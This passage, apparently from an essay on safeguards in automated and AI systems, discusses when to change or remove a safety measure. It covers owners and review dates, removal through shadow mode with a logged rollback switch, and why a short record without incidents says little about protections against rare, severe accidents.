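Measures accumulate partly because people are assigned to add them but no one is assigned to remove them. Each measure should therefore have a named owner and a review date. The owner should keep a short record of the misbehaviour the measure addresses, the assumptions behind it, the latest test results and the result that would justify removing it. The review should happen earlier if there is a new model, a new data source or a change in who uses the system.

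Several signs suggest that a measure needs changing:

- Its net benefit is negative in a fresh test, by more than chance can explain.
- A simpler measure now catches most of the same errors.
- It fires so often that it, and not the model, decides the results.
- People have found ways around it, such as approving everything automatically.
- Its own outages cost more than the errors it prevents.
- Nobody can say what it is for.

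A measure that never fires isn't on the list, because although it may be useless, it may also guard against something that hasn't happened yet. The owner can test whether it still works by injecting the fault it is meant to catch. If nobody knows what a measure is for, the owner should find out before changing or removing it.

Changing a measure is often better than removing it. In its recall, Cruise kept the pullover but narrowed the conditions for using it. The invoice company could limit its check to handwritten invoices.

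A team can remove a measure safely by reversing the steps it took to introduce it. It first looks for anything that depends on the measure, such as a second check that runs only on cases the measure flags. It then returns the measure to shadow mode for a small random share of cases, so that the measure records what it would have done but doesn't act. If losses stay within a limit agreed beforehand, the team extends this to more cases; otherwise, it restores the measure immediately. Restoring it quickly requires a switch that works without a new software release. The team should restrict who can use the switch, log every use and test it before it is needed. Once the measure has been off for an agreed period, the team should delete its code, because code that nobody runs or maintains may not work if someone later turns it back on.

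### The danger of removing safeguards too soon

One objection is that this procedure will lead companies to remove safeguards after a few weeks without an incident. Many safeguards exist for events that almost never happen, so a short test will nearly always make them look like a waste of money. The people who run the test may also want to remove the measure because it slows them down.

The objection is right about measures against rare, severe losses. Suppose a safeguard costs \$20,000 a year and is meant to prevent a \$10 million accident. It is worth keeping if it reduces the yearly chance of that accident by at least one in 500. By the rule of three, a company would need about 1,500 accident-free years without the safeguard to show that the chance was below one in 500, so one accident-free year is almost no evidence. A negative result in a shadow test is therefore a good reason to remove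 the invoice check, which deals with frequent \$10 errors, but not an emergency brake.

However, a short record is equally weak evidence that a measure is harmless, so keeping it isn't automatically the cautious choice. If a company waited for statistics before changing how its cars pull over after a collision, more people would have to get hurt first. When losses are rare and severe, the decision has to rest on how the accident would happen. The team might remove the emergency brake because the machine can no longer move fast enough to injure anyone, or because a better brake has passed the same tests, including tests of the cases that only the old one handled. Without such a reason, the team should keep the brake and work on reducing the false alarms.
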